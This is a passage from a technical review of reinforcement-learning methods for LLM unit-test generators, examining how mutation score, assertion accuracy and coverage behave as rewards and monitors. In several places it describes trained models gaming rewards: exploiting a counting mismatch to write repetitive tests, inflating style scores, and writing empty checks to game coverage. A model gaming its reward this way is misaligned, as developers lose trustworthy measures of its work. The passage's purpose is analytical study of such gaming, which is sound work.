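|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | sees only the task | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | asked to break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | UTGen training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | sees only the task | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | asked to break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
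| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | UTGen training | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | sees only the task | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | asked to break the program | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

For the 7B model, asking for a failing test raised the attack rate by 13.5 points and lowered output accuracy by 16.5 points, so the joint rate hardly changed. Two 8B Llama models showed the same pattern, but the 32B model and GPT-4o lost no output accuracy. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how well a model can work out the right answer for a hard input, and may matter less for stronger models.

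Prasad and colleagues train UTGen with supervised learning. They have a language model introduce faults into correct programs, sample inputs, keep those that produce different outputs in the faulty and correct versions, and take the expected output from the correct version. They also add a written explanation of why that output is right. The model trained on these fault-revealing inputs and correct outputs improved on both measures.

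In the UTGen debugging experiment, UTGen's more revealing test inputs helped only when an extra step made their expected outputs more reliable. A model repaired faulty programs over three rounds, using generated tests as feedback. The extra step was to predict each expected output eight times and keep the majority answer. With this step, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fixed 37.5% of the programs using UTGen's tests and 34.8% using tests written from the task description alone. Without it, the rate fell to 26.2% with UTGen's tests and 30.8% with the others.

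### Later adversarial test generators

ATGen rewards a test for a correct output and adds a further reward if the test also exposes the fault. Its "attack rate" is what Prasad and colleagues call the joint rate, and its "input attack rate" is what they call the attack rate. *ATGen* compares three rewards before adding an adversary.

| Rewarded | Output accuracy | Input attack rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
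| output accuracy and input attack, separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| joint success only | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| all three | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

Rewarding the input attack rate raised it by 15 points, but the joint rate stayed at about 30% because the extra attacking inputs came with wrong expected outputs. The input attack rate is therefore a poor indicator of usable tests here.

ATGen uses GPT-4o-mini, without further training, as its adversary. GPT-4o-mini writes several solutions to the task, and the system replaces the current program with a wrong solution that passes the test generator's current test. The training programs therefore become harder as the tests improve. On the fixed evaluation set, the joint rate of the 7B model rose from 14.4% to 34.0% with reinforcement learning alone and to 37.0% with the adversary, so most of the gain did not depend on a changing adversary.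 The trade-off between input attack rate and output accuracy returned when the system could sample up to 30 solutions instead of 10 to find a harder program. The attack rate rose from 48.0% to 49.9%, and accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

The experiments also included a variant that used programs GPT-4o-mini had been instructed to make subtly faulty, instead of programs with natural mistakes. Output accuracy reached 76.3%, the highest in that comparison, but the joint rate was only 32.7%, against 36.2% with natural mistakes. Ranking by output accuracy would therefore have put the worse test generator first. The paper's explanation is that artificial faults made the attack reward hard to earn, so the model concentrated on the accuracy reward.

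Filtering candidate programs on the APPS benchmark with ten ATGen tests gave 35.0% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for UTGen's tests and 38.3% for human-written ones. Using more than ten tests did not improve accuracy further, possibly because the reward is computed for each test separately, with no credit for covering different faults.

In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues compare a separate test generator, which sees the code it attacks, with a single model that writes both code and tests and sees only the task when it writes tests. Both systems are rewarded for tests that are valid and difficult for the coder, and neither reward includes mutation score. The separate test generator had higher accuracy but a lower mutation score at all three model sizes. At 7B, its accuracy over five tests was 37.2% against 35.1%, and its mutation score was 53.1% against 55.6%. The paper's combined score multiplies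 the two and puts the separate test generator slightly ahead (19.7 against 19.5), so the combined score alone doesn't show that it was worse at rejecting mutants. Both systems beat the untrained 7B model on both measures, which had 28.7% accuracy and a 51.3% mutation score.

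## Mutation score as a reward: MIST-RL and TestSmith

Code-A1 left mutation score out of its reward, so Wang and colleagues could use it to judge the trained tests. MIST-RL and TestSmith make it the main part of the reward. Mutation score had a good reputation as an evaluation metric. *TestGenEval* (2024), a benchmark for writing unit tests for real-world code, warns that models can game coverage and pass rates but describes mutation score as "much harder to game". How reliable mutation score remains once models are trained on it depends partly on how closely mutants resemble real faults.

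### Mutants and real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. They built 480 pairs of test suites. The suites in each pair differed by a single test, which exposed the real fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite that exposes the fault should also reject more mutants.

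The mutation score rose in 362 of the 480 pairs (75%), partly because a test that reaches new code rejects many mutants there regardless of what it checks. In the 258 pairs where the better test ran no new code, the score rose only 59% of the time, usually by one to three mutants.

For 95 of the 357 faults (27%), no fault-revealing test rejected any additional mutant. Just and colleagues examined these faults by hand and thought that better mutation operators, the rules that generate mutants, could imitate 32 of them, for example by deleting a return statement or swapping two arguments. They saw no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm, which no small edit to the correct program reproduces.

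A second experiment used 35,141 suites from automatic test-generation tools. For 194 faults, some suites detected the fault and others did not. Just and colleagues compared the two groups on mutants in code that both groups ran. The suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194 faults.

But they did not control for the number of tests, which had inflated the correlations in Inozemtseva and Holmes's study of coverage. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) used 231 faults from the same Java collection and 68 from C programs. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied freely, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of equal size. For only about 1% of the mutants did largely the same tests detect both the mutant and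 the real fault. Papadakis and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the other 99%.

Suites with the highest mutation scores were still better at detecting faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top tenth with random suites of the same size and found a statistically significant difference for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults. For those faults, the top suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to detect the Java ones and 46 points more likely to detect the C ones.

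This favors using mutation score as a reward more than as a monitor. GRPO mostly reinforces the highest-scoring suites in a small group, and those suites did find more faults. A monitor has to show how much the tests have improved, and a rise of a few points at constant suite size is weak evidence of that when the correlation is 0.2 or less.

### Equivalent and trivial mutants

The teaching notes *Lecture 2* use a small function, `min(a, b)`, to show why many mutants carry no information. It returns `a` if `a < b` and otherwise returns `b`. One mutant changes `<` to `>`, so it returns the larger number, and any test with two different numbers rejects it. Another deletes the comparison and always returns `b`, so any test in which `a` is smaller rejects it. A third changes `<` to `<=`. This is an equivalent mutant because the change matters only when the numbers are equal, and then both versions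 return the same value.

The first two are trivial mutants, which almost any test rejects. A single test that checks that `min(1, 2)` is 1 therefore earns the highest possible score, two out of three.

Equivalent mutants lower the maximum score by the same amount for every suite, so they do not change which suite in a GRPO group scores highest. Trivial mutants raise the scores of even weak suites. Both narrow the range in which the score can distinguish good tests from mediocre ones. Trivial mutants are easy to remove, but identifying every equivalent mutant is undecidable in general. Researchers usually exclude every mutant that their complete pool of tests fails to reject, as Inozemtseva and Holmes did, but this also excludes mutants that a better test would have caught.

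### How MIST-RL rewards a test

*MIST-RL* (March 2026) argues that existing test generators write too many similar tests. Its example is CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write unit tests. When CodeRM-8B wrote 20 tests per problem, the first five accounted for more than 85% of the suite's mutation score. About 60% of the later assertions checked logic whose mutants earlier tests had already rejected.

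MIST-RL trains CodeRM-8B further with GRPO, in groups of eight suites and for at most 1,000 steps. It uses no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward holds the model near its starting point. A purpose-built program creates the mutants with six kinds of operator:

- arithmetic, such as `+` to `-`;
- relational, such as `<` to `<=`, `>=` or `!=`;
- logical, which swaps `and` and `or`;
- assignment, such as `+=` to `-=`;
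- constants, such as a number n to n + 1, n − 1, −n, 0 or 1;
- unary, which flips a sign.

The system checks the tests in a suite in the order in which the model wrote them. The reward for test t depends on which of three cases applies:

- The test fails on the correct program, and earns a penalty.
- The test passes on the correct program but rejects no mutant that earlier tests missed. It earns −ρₜ, where ρₜ = 0.5 × e^(t/10).
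- The test passes and rejects new mutants. It earns β × (value of the new rejections) + 0.05 × (assertion quality).

The system then adds up these rewards and divides by the square root of the number of tests.

The penalty for a redundant test grows with its position, from 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth and 2.03 for the fourteenth. The paper's pseudocode sets β to 1 and values each new rejection at 1 plus a hundredth of the number of mutants, or 1.1 for a function with ten mutants. With these values and ignoring the other terms, a test that could reject one new mutant is worth writing if its chance of doing so is above 36% for the second test, or above 65% for the fourteenth.

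Assertion quality is a style score, like those in RLSQM. It favours varied and specific assertions, such as exact comparisons, over general true-or-false checks. A model could raise this score by piling assertions into one test, so MIST-RL caps the term, citing reward hacking as the reason. Assertion quality is the smallest part of the reward, however, and the mutation term has no comparable safeguard, except that it counts only new rejections.

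The table applies the reward to the shipping function from the first section and its ten mutants. It uses the pseudocode's values and leaves out assertion quality.

| Position | Test | New mutants rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 kg, standard → 5 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 12 kg, standard → 9 | 3 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 4 kg, express → 10 | 2 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 12 kg, express → 18 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 11 kg, express → 14 | 2 | 2.20 |
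| 6 | 15 kg, standard → 15 | 0 | −0.91 |

The first five tests together reject all nine mutants that can be rejected. Their rewards add up to 9.9, and dividing by √5 gives 4.4. But the fifth test, the 11 kg express parcel, would have rejected all nine by itself. A suite with only that test earns the full 9.9, and adding the 4 kg standard parcel lowers the reward to 6.6.

The one-test suite accepts a program that omits the check for express delivery and doubles every price. One test of a standard parcel would catch this. MIST-RL's own mutant generator would make more than ten mutants for this function, but catching them never requires a standard parcel. Any change to the price before doubling is still visible after doubling, and `if express` contains no operator or constant to alter. Once the suite covers the right weights with express parcels, any test of a standard parcel is redundant under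 the reward.

Just and colleagues' test-suite pairs suggest how often this could happen with real faults. In 118 of their 480 pairs, the better test exposed a real fault but rejected no additional mutant, so a rule like MIST-RL's would have penalised it. That probably overstates the problem, because the developers' suites were already thorough, whereas a new suite of six tests leaves more mutants for the next test to reject. But the problem could also be worse for MIST-RL, because none of its six operators deletes code, and Just and colleagues found that mutants made by deleting statements were among those most often linked to real faults.

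### What the two mechanisms contributed

MIST-RL removed parts of its reward one at a time and measured the effect on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with thorough reference tests. Without the redundancy penalty, the mutation score stayed high but the average suite grew from 6.14 tests to 14.20. Redundant tests don't reduce the number of mutants a suite rejects, so anyone who watched only mutation score during training would have missed that suites had more than doubled in length.

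The other variant rewarded every rejected mutant, including those that earlier tests had already rejected. Its mutation score was only 65.1%, compared with 74.0% for the full system, and the model settled on simple, repetitive tests. The reward differed slightly from the mutation score because it counted each test's rejections separately, whereas the score counted distinct mutants rejected by the whole suite. The model learned to exploit this difference. Neither variant appears in the reranking experiment, so it is unclear whether longer or more repetitive suites would have selected worse programs.

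### Mutation score and reranking

MIST-RL tested the suites by using them to choose among candidate programs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 10 or 20 candidates for each HumanEval+ problem, and the test generator wrote a suite for each of several candidates. Every candidate ran against every suite and earned one vote for each suite it passed completely, and the candidate with the most votes was selected. The numbers below are problems out of 164, converted from the paper's percentages. "Correct suites" is the paper's "source pass" rate, which measures whether the tests agree with the correct program.

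| Tests written by | Tests per suite | Correct suites | Mutation score | Solved, 10 candidates | Solved, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B (before training) | 7.61 | 70.6% | 45.5% | 75 | 101 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.12 | 74.3% | 58.7% | 73 | 91 |
| MIST-RL (after training) | 6.14 | 74.9% | 74.0% | 80 | 103 |
| random choice | – | – | – | 37 | 37 |
| perfect choice | – | – | – | 115 | 123 |

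Training raised mutation score by 28.5 points, and reranking solved five more problems with 10 candidates and two more with 20. These scales have different ceilings, so the gains are easier to compare as shares of the improvement that was still possible. Mutation score could have risen by 54.5 points, and training achieved 52% of that, or more if any equivalent mutants were left in the pool. With 10 candidates, reranking with perfect tests would have solved 40 more problems than reranking with CodeRM-8B's tests, and MIST-RL's tests achieved five of that possible 40, or 12.5%. With 20 candidates, they achieved two of a possible 22, or 9%.

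Even the gain of five problems could be due to chance. In the most favourable case, the trained model's tests solved every problem that CodeRM-8B's tests solved, plus five more. A two-sided sign test then gives a p-value of 0.06, the probability that five coin tosses all land the same way. If the trained model's tests lost some problems and gained more than five, the evidence is weaker.

*MIST-RL* attributes the better reranking directly to the higher mutation score, but the paper's own table counts against this. Qwen3-14B's tests had a higher mutation score than CodeRM-8B's and were more often correct, yet reranking with them solved two fewer problems with 10 candidates and ten fewer with 20. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models do not necessarily write better tests. It also suggests that the link between mutation score and usefulness for reranking was weak even before optimisation,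 since neither model had trained on mutation score in these experiments.

The experiment's design offers some reasons for the weak link. During training, the model writes tests for a correct program it can read, so it can get expected outputs by tracing the code. During reranking, it reads a candidate that may be wrong, and if it is, tracing the code can give a wrong expected output. Mutation score on correct programs does not measure how well the model detects that code contradicts the task description.

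Under the voting rule, a suite with a single wrong expected value normally fails every correct program, so it contributes no useful vote, however many mutants its other tests reject. MIST-RL raised the share of correct suites by only four points. If the candidates tend to be wrong in more basic ways than one altered operator, weak tests may already reject most of them. The additional mutants that the trained tests reject would then correspond to mistakes that few candidates make.

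MIST-RL cut the average suite by 19%, so the higher mutation score cannot be an effect of suite size. The relevant correlation from Papadakis and colleagues is therefore the one for suites of equal size, which was weak. The small reranking gain is about what one would expect from a weak correlation, though reranking is a different task from finding faults in large Java and C programs.

Both scores rose, the reward by a large amount and the downstream score by a small, statistically uncertain one. This looks more like partial decoupling than a reversal. The paper compares only the start and end of training, so it is unclear whether reranking accuracy kept pace at first and then stalled. Huang and colleagues, who use mutation score both as a reward and as an evaluation metric, have since re-implemented MIST-RL on another base model.

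### Which mutants, and which problems

The degree to which the 74.0% is a held-out result depends on where the evaluation mutants and the training problems came from. The paper is ambiguous about the mutants. It describes the benchmarks as coming with their own mutants, but its appendix documents only the mutant generator that MIST-RL's developers built for training.

The paper's showcase example also comes from that generator. The function checks whether rotating a list can sort it. The mutant starts its loop at 2 instead of 1, so it misses lists that need a rotation by exactly one place. CodeRM-8B's longer tests did not reject the mutant, but the trained model's test with the input [2, 1] did. The fault is realistic and the test is good, but raising a constant by one is also what the training operators do. If all the evaluation mutants came from the same generator, the model was evaluated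 on the kinds of fault it was trained on, and the 28.5-point gain overstates the improvement on other faults.

The appendix does not name a training dataset. It does mention that a repair step, which removes the unfinished last lines of a truncated test suite, rescued 12.4% of otherwise invalid outputs "in our HumanEval+ experiments" and made reinforcement learning more data-efficient. That may be loose wording, or it may mean that some training took place on HumanEval+ itself. The results on other benchmarks are consistent with the second reading:

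| Benchmark | CodeRM-8B | MIST-RL | Gain | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 45.5% | 74.0% | 28.5 | 52% |
| MBPP+ | 61.1% | 70.3% | 9.2 | 24% |
| DS-1000 | 49.1% | 57.9% | 8.8 | 17% |

On MBPP+ (an extended MBPP) and DS-1000 (data-science tasks), the gain was about a third as large. This is not proof, because a benchmark can respond better to training for many reasons, and DS-1000 tasks are quite unlike HumanEval+ ones. But the gain on these two benchmarks is the safer estimate of what the training achieved on unfamiliar problems. The reranking experiment used only HumanEval+, so the same doubt applies to its five problems.

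According to the appendix, the system saves time by counting only "vulnerable" mutants towards the reward. It defines these as mutants that make the correct solution fail, which makes little sense, or that a smoke test (a quick check that the program runs at all) can reject. Read literally, this definition keeps the trivial mutants and discards the hard ones, the opposite of the system's stated aim. The developers may have described the filter backwards, but if the description is accurate, the reward stops growing once a suite rejects the easy mutants, and any skill at catching subtle faults is a by-product.

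The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The main text weights each mutant by the complexity of the code around it, while the pseudocode gives all mutants of a function the same weight. The settings table lists a β of 3 and a penalty of −1 for a wrong test, while the pseudocode uses a β of 1 and a penalty of −10. With the larger β, the model would write more speculative tests before the redundancy penalty stopped it. These differences do not affect the measured results, but they make it hard to tell which reward produced those results.

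The paper does not state whether the source pass rate counts tests or whole suites. If it counts whole suites, and if an incorrect suite gets no credit for the mutants it rejects, then the mutation score cannot exceed the source pass rate. On HumanEval+, the trained model has a mutation score of 74.0% and a source pass rate of 74.9%, so its correct suites would have rejected about 99% of the mutants, compared with 64% for CodeRM-8B. Those suites would have had almost no mutants left to reject, so the score could have risen much further only if more suites were correct.

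### TestSmith and a score of 100%

*TestSmith*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, explicitly reports that its pool of synthetic bugs was exhausted. It trains Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding tests that catch these bugs and penalising tests that fail on correct code. Some of the bugs are conventional mutants. A language model writes the others, which include logic errors, boundary mistakes, type errors and unhandled cases. This pool is more varied than MIST-RL's and may include some of the faults that Just and colleagues found simple operators do not cover.

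As with TCS, training proceeded in stages, because the hardest tasks yield almost no reward at first. The first stage used single functions with changed operators, the second single functions with bugs written by a language model, and the third tasks that spanned several files. On 500 held-out problems, the results changed as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 74.99% | 100% |
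| Pass@5 | 56.50% | 74.19% |

Line and branch coverage reached 99.22% after training.

Once a model's mutation score reaches 100%, it can still drop if the tests get worse, but it can't rise if they improve. Two versions of the model might both score 100% even though one catches many more real bugs, so the score wouldn't help a developer choose between them. A full score may also require very little. For the `min` function, the test `min(1, 2)` scores 100% once the equivalent mutant is excluded. The same test passes a Java program that compares the numbers by checking whether `a - b` is negative, which fails when very large numbers make the subtraction overflow and the result change sign. Overflow is one of the faults that Just and colleagues found no mutation operator could generally imitate.

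The abstract of *TestSmith* does not explain how its developers computed the 100% mutation score. If even one mutant in a hundred had been equivalent, the score could not have exceeded 99%, so the equivalent mutants must have been removed. The usual ways of removing them also remove mutants that are merely hard to reject. Limiting the pool to bugs known to be catchable makes a score of 100% attainable but less impressive.

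The Pass@5 figure suggests another possible filter. Pass@5 usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If success here means that a suite passes on the correct program, then five attempts produced no correct suite for about a quarter of the problems. Those problems could not have contributed valid rejections, so a 100% score over all 500 problems seems impossible unless the calculation left them out or credited incorrect tests that reject the correct program as well as the mutants. *TestGenEval* avoids this confusion by reporting two mutation scores, one for all suites and one for passing tests only. The second score can reach 100% even when many suites are unusable.

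By the same reading, Pass@5 is the more informative result of the two, since it rose by 17.7 points and is still 26 points below 100%. It partly depends on the reward, because training penalised tests that fail on correct code. Coverage was not part of the reward, but at 99.22% it also has almost no room to rise. Results on the 500 held-out problems do not show whether the tests would catch bugs from a source other than the one used for the reward.

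A harder pool of mutants would restore some of the score's range. Wang, Li and Zhi (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Synthetic Bug Feedback for LLM-Based Unit Test Generation*, take records of past bugs, identify the mechanism behind each one, and plant the same kind of mistake wherever it could plausibly occur in the method under test. A language model then revises its tests until they catch the planted bugs. Wang, Li and Zhi report improvements on tasks from Defects4J, the published collection of real Java faults that grew out of Just and colleagues' study. They use the planted bugs to guide the revision of individual tests, not as a training reward, so we don't yet know how quickly a model trained on that pool would exhaust it too.

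## Several metrics in one reward: the Ockhamareto experiments

MIST-RL and TestSmith add penalties for bad tests to a reward based on mutation score. Ockhamareto, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, combines assertion accuracy, mutation score and suite size in one reward. They report accuracy, mutation score and coverage separately for every model, so their tables show how each metric changed as training raised the combined reward. The name joins Ockham's razor, the principle of adding no more complexity than necessary, with the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every count.

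### The three parts of the reward

The largest part is a score for the whole suite:

suite reward = 0.2 × assertion accuracy + 0.8 × mutation score

A suite that does not run scores 0. The two shipping suites from the first section score 0.63 (exact prices) and 0.28 (type checks), so the formula ranks them correctly. One point of mutation score adds as much reward as four points of accuracy. In a suite of five tests, an invalid test lowers the reward by 0.04. Replacing a trivial valid test with a harder one that would reject another 10% of the mutants therefore raises the expected reward if the harder test has more than a 1 in 3 chance of being valid. Huang and colleagues took the weights from earlier work and did not vary them, so it is unclear how much the results depend on them.

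The reward in the Ockhamareto experiments gives no weight to coverage because models can game it with empty checks, such as the `is not None` assertion in the first section, and because it correlates highly with mutation score but is the weaker measure. Coverage thus became a held-out metric, although the paper does not describe it as one.

The second part is a bonus for small suites. Within each group of eight, one suite dominates another if it is at least as good, has no more tests, and is strictly better on one of these counts. Only suites that no other suite dominates receive

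bonus = 0.15 + 0.15 × rank

where the rank runs from 0 to 1 and favours suites with fewer tests. The main text of the paper measures "at least as good" by the suite reward, while the pseudocode uses mutation score alone, so it is unclear whether accuracy helps a suite to earn the bonus. The next table shows an invented group of four suites in which every test is valid, with evenly spaced ranks.

| Tests in suite | Mutation score | Suite reward | Bonus | Total |
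|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.225 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

The suite of five tests gets no bonus because the suite of three rejects as many mutants. As a result, the suite of five earns a lower reward than the single test, which rejects half as many. Huang and colleagues chose this rule over a fixed penalty per test because a penalty would impose the same trade-off between tests and mutants on every function. The size of the bonus still limits how many mutants a small suite can miss and still earn a higher reward than a larger one, since the full 0.30 equals 37.5 points of mutation score.

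The bonus also worsens the blind spot that MIST-RL's reward had on the shipping function. A suite with only the 11 kg express parcel dominates every longer suite, so a suite that adds a standard parcel to catch a program that doubles every price loses the bonus.

The third part gives credit to individual tests. Each valid test gets a share, the number of mutants it was the first to reject divided by all mutants, and a test that fails on the reference solution gets a negative value instead. Then

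credit of a test = 0.5 × (its share − the average share in the suite)

Training adds this credit to the suite's advantage, but only for the words in that test. In the six-test shipping suite from the previous section, the tests were the first to reject 1, 3, 2, 1, 2 and 0 of the ten mutants, so their credits are −0.025, +0.075, +0.025, −0.025, +0.025 and −0.075. The tests for the 4 kg standard parcel and the 12 kg express parcel get negative credit even though each caught a mutant that no earlier test had caught, because they caught fewer new mutants than average. Credits could be matched to words for only 67.8% of the suites, and training used the suite's advantage alone for the rest.

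### Higher accuracy, fewer faults caught

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for 240 steps. For comparison, they also trained it with their own version of MIST-RL, and with plain GRPO on the suite reward, without the bonus or the per-test credit. Each table cell gives assertion accuracy, then fault detection, both in percent. Fault detection means mutation score, except on CodeContests, where it is the share of wrong human submissions that the suite rejects. ULT consists of Python library functions like those in the training data, and TestGenEval-Lite's tasks come from real projects such as the web framework Django.

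| Benchmark | Untrained | Plain GRPO | MIST-RL, re-implemented | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | 27.6 / 14.5 | 42.0 / 18.9 | 72.7 / 31.3 | 68.8 / 49.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 86.2 / 69.1 | 86.5 / 69.2 | 96.7 / 74.5 | 94.5 / 81.6 |
| MBPP+ | 78.6 / 58.5 | 78.4 / 57.9 | 93.1 / 64.0 | 93.7 / 67.8 |
| CodeContests | 13.8 / 11.6 | 21.2 / 10.0 | 64.1 / 32.4 | 61.5 / 44.6 |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 46.7 / 16.6 | 76.7 / 13.6 | 85.0 / 18.4 | 57.6 / 23.1 |

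Plain GRPO raised accuracy on TestGenEval-Lite by 30 points while fault detection fell by 3. On CodeContests, accuracy rose by 7.4 points and fault detection fell by 1.6. Applying the suite-reward formula to these averages gives a combined score that rose from 22.6 to 26.2 on TestGenEval-Lite and from 12.0 to 12.2 on CodeContests. A developer who monitored only the combined reward would have seen progress on both benchmarks, although fault detection, which has four times the weight of accuracy, had declined. On ULT, both components improved, but accuracy still supplied about 45% of the increase in the combined score despite its lower weight, because it rose by three times as many points as fault detection.

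The declines in fault detection are uncertain for two reasons. First, the table counts only the first five tests of each suite, while the reward counted all of them. On ULT, suites from the plain GRPO model and the other baselines averaged 12 to 16 tests, so the later tests may have caught faults that the table leaves out. Second, the declines are small, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family three times with the same reward for 50 steps, and the share of wrong programs that its tests caught ranged from 11.9% to 14.8%. Declines of 1.6 and 3.0 points could therefore be chance. The 30-point rise in accuracy is much too large to be chance, but it brought no visible gain in fault detection.

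The comparison between the two stronger systems does not depend on such small differences. MIST-RL had higher accuracy than Ockhamareto on four of the five benchmarks and lower fault detection on all five. On TestGenEval-Lite, its accuracy was 27 points higher and its fault detection about 5 points lower.

### Accuracy traded against kills

The same conflict appears within one system when the weight of the per-test credit changes. All rows give results on ULT, in percent except for the number of tests.

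| Credit weight | Assertion accuracy | Mutation score | Statement coverage | Tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | 41.2 | 57.8 | 3.07 |
| 0.25 | 74.6 | 45.4 | 64.2 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 (default) | 68.8 | 49.9 | 63.1 | 2.60 |
| 0.75 | 62.5 | 43.1 | 54.7 | 2.18 |

Between weights of 0 and 0.5, accuracy fell by 8.3 points while mutation score rose by 8.7. The per-test credit penalises tests that fail on the reference solution, but it also penalises an easy valid test that catches nothing new whenever other tests in the suite catch something. The model can therefore gain by trying harder tests, some of which will have wrong expected values.

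The drop at 0.75 seems to have a different cause. Huang and colleagues report that the share of valid suites fell from 85% at the default to 73%, which they attribute to unstable training. Invalid suites score 0. If that applies to both columns, the average mutation score among valid suites was about the same at the two weights (58.7% and 59.0%), and their accuracy was higher at 0.75 (85.6% against 80.9%). The drop may therefore reflect more invalid suites rather than a further trade of accuracy for mutation score. The paper does not give the share of valid suites for the two lowest weights, so those results can't be corrected in the same way.

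Changing the weight of the small-suite bonus affected mutation score but had little effect on accuracy. With bonus weights of 0, 0.15 and 0.30, mutation score was 40.0%, 49.9% and 47.2%, while accuracy stayed between 67.2% and 68.8%.

The conflict was clearer in larger models. After Ockhamareto training, mutation score rose with model size, from 49.9% at 4 billion parameters to 54.3% at 9 billion and 61.0% at 27 billion, while accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.2% and 60.1%. Before training, accuracy had risen with size, from 27.6% to 54.6%. Choosing among the trained models by accuracy would have selected the smallest, which had the lowest mutation score.

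Liang and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish whether a model trained for kills gets worse at working out expected outputs or attempts harder inputs. Their test generator sees only a description of the task and writes five inputs with expected outputs. They trained it three times with each of three versions of a reward. They then measured it on 142 tasks, each with a fixed set of 5 to 19 wrong programs. "Input kill" is the share of wrong programs that the inputs would expose if every expected output were right, and "effective kill" counts only tests whose expected output is right.

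| Reward after 50 steps | Assertion accuracy | Input kill | Effective kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 28.6% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| validity and accuracy, no credit for kills | 47.0% | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| plus effective kill | 45.6% | 23.6% | 14.2% |
| plus effective kill and input kill | 40.7% | 24.4% | 13.7% |

Each way of crediting kills lowered accuracy and raised input kill. To find out why accuracy fell, the experimenters took 64 tasks from the training pool, kept the inputs that each trained model had chosen, and discarded the outputs. Every model then filled in the outputs for every set of inputs. Accuracy averaged 3.8 points lower on the inputs chosen by the model rewarded for effective kill, whichever model supplied the outputs. On identical inputs, that model was 1.2 points more accurate than the model that got no credit for kills, so its accuracy fell because it chose harder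 inputs.

This explanation probably applies to Ockhamareto too, though perhaps less strongly, because its test generator can read the reference solution and trace the code. Prasad and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they only prompted models to break a program. A fall in accuracy during training for kills is therefore poor evidence that the tests are getting worse.

It is also not evidence that they are getting better. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the reward that gave no credit for kills had the highest effective kill, but its lead was well within the variation between runs. The untrained model's tests were mostly invalid, and at that stage getting more outputs right was as useful as finding harder inputs. These runs were short, and the two metrics may conflict more as training continues.

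### Coverage outside the reward

Ockhamareto training raised statement and branch coverage on all five benchmarks, although neither was part of the reward. On ULT, statement coverage rose from 21.6% to 63.1% and branch coverage from 20.5% to 62.7%. Coverage would probably have stayed low if the model had raised its mutation score by some trick unrelated to testing more of the program.

Statement coverage and fault detection moved in the same direction in 11 of the 15 comparisons between a trained system and the untrained model (three systems on five benchmarks). In the other four, fault detection changed by 3 points or less. Two of those four are plain GRPO's declines in fault detection on CodeContests and TestGenEval-Lite. On TestGenEval-Lite, fault detection fell while statement coverage rose from 18.6% to 22.9%. A developer tracking only coverage would have missed both declines.

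Coverage was better than accuracy at ranking the trained systems. Ockhamareto ranked first on both coverage and fault detection on every benchmark, but first on accuracy only on MBPP+. Coverage was less reliable for finer choices, such as the credit weight. It peaks at a weight of 0.25, while mutation score peaks at 0.5, though coverage differs by only about a point between the two.

A test can reject a mutant only if it runs the changed code, so coverage can reveal an implausible mutation score. But coverage stayed informative in a setting where no part of the reward encouraged the model to run code for its own sake.

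### Wrong programs written by people

On CodeContests, fault detection rose from 11.6% to 44.6%. This is the best evidence that the gain extends beyond artificial faults, because human contestants wrote the faulty programs. Training used only mutants from Cosmic Ray, a tool that makes small changes such as swapping an operator or replacing `break` with `continue`. Contestants also choose wrong algorithms or overlook special cases, mistakes that no single small edit reproduces.

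Much of the gain, however, came from writing runnable tests with correct outputs. Accuracy on CodeContests rose from 13.8% to 61.5%, and statement coverage from 24.5% to 65.8%. A model that had learned only to write such tests would also have rejected many more wrong programs. The comparison with MIST-RL controls for this better, because MIST-RL's accuracy was similar (64.1%). Ockhamareto's rejection rate for wrong submissions was still 12.2 percentage points higher, with 38% fewer tests. That part of the gain must come from which tests the model chose to write or the order in which it wrote them.

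The share of wrong submissions that a suite rejects is a common measure of test quality, but it can be misread. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, the 2022 paper that introduced the dataset, distinguishes wrong programs from programs that are correct but too slow. If contest judges rejected some submissions only for being slow, short tests would not catch them, and even an excellent suite would score below 100%.

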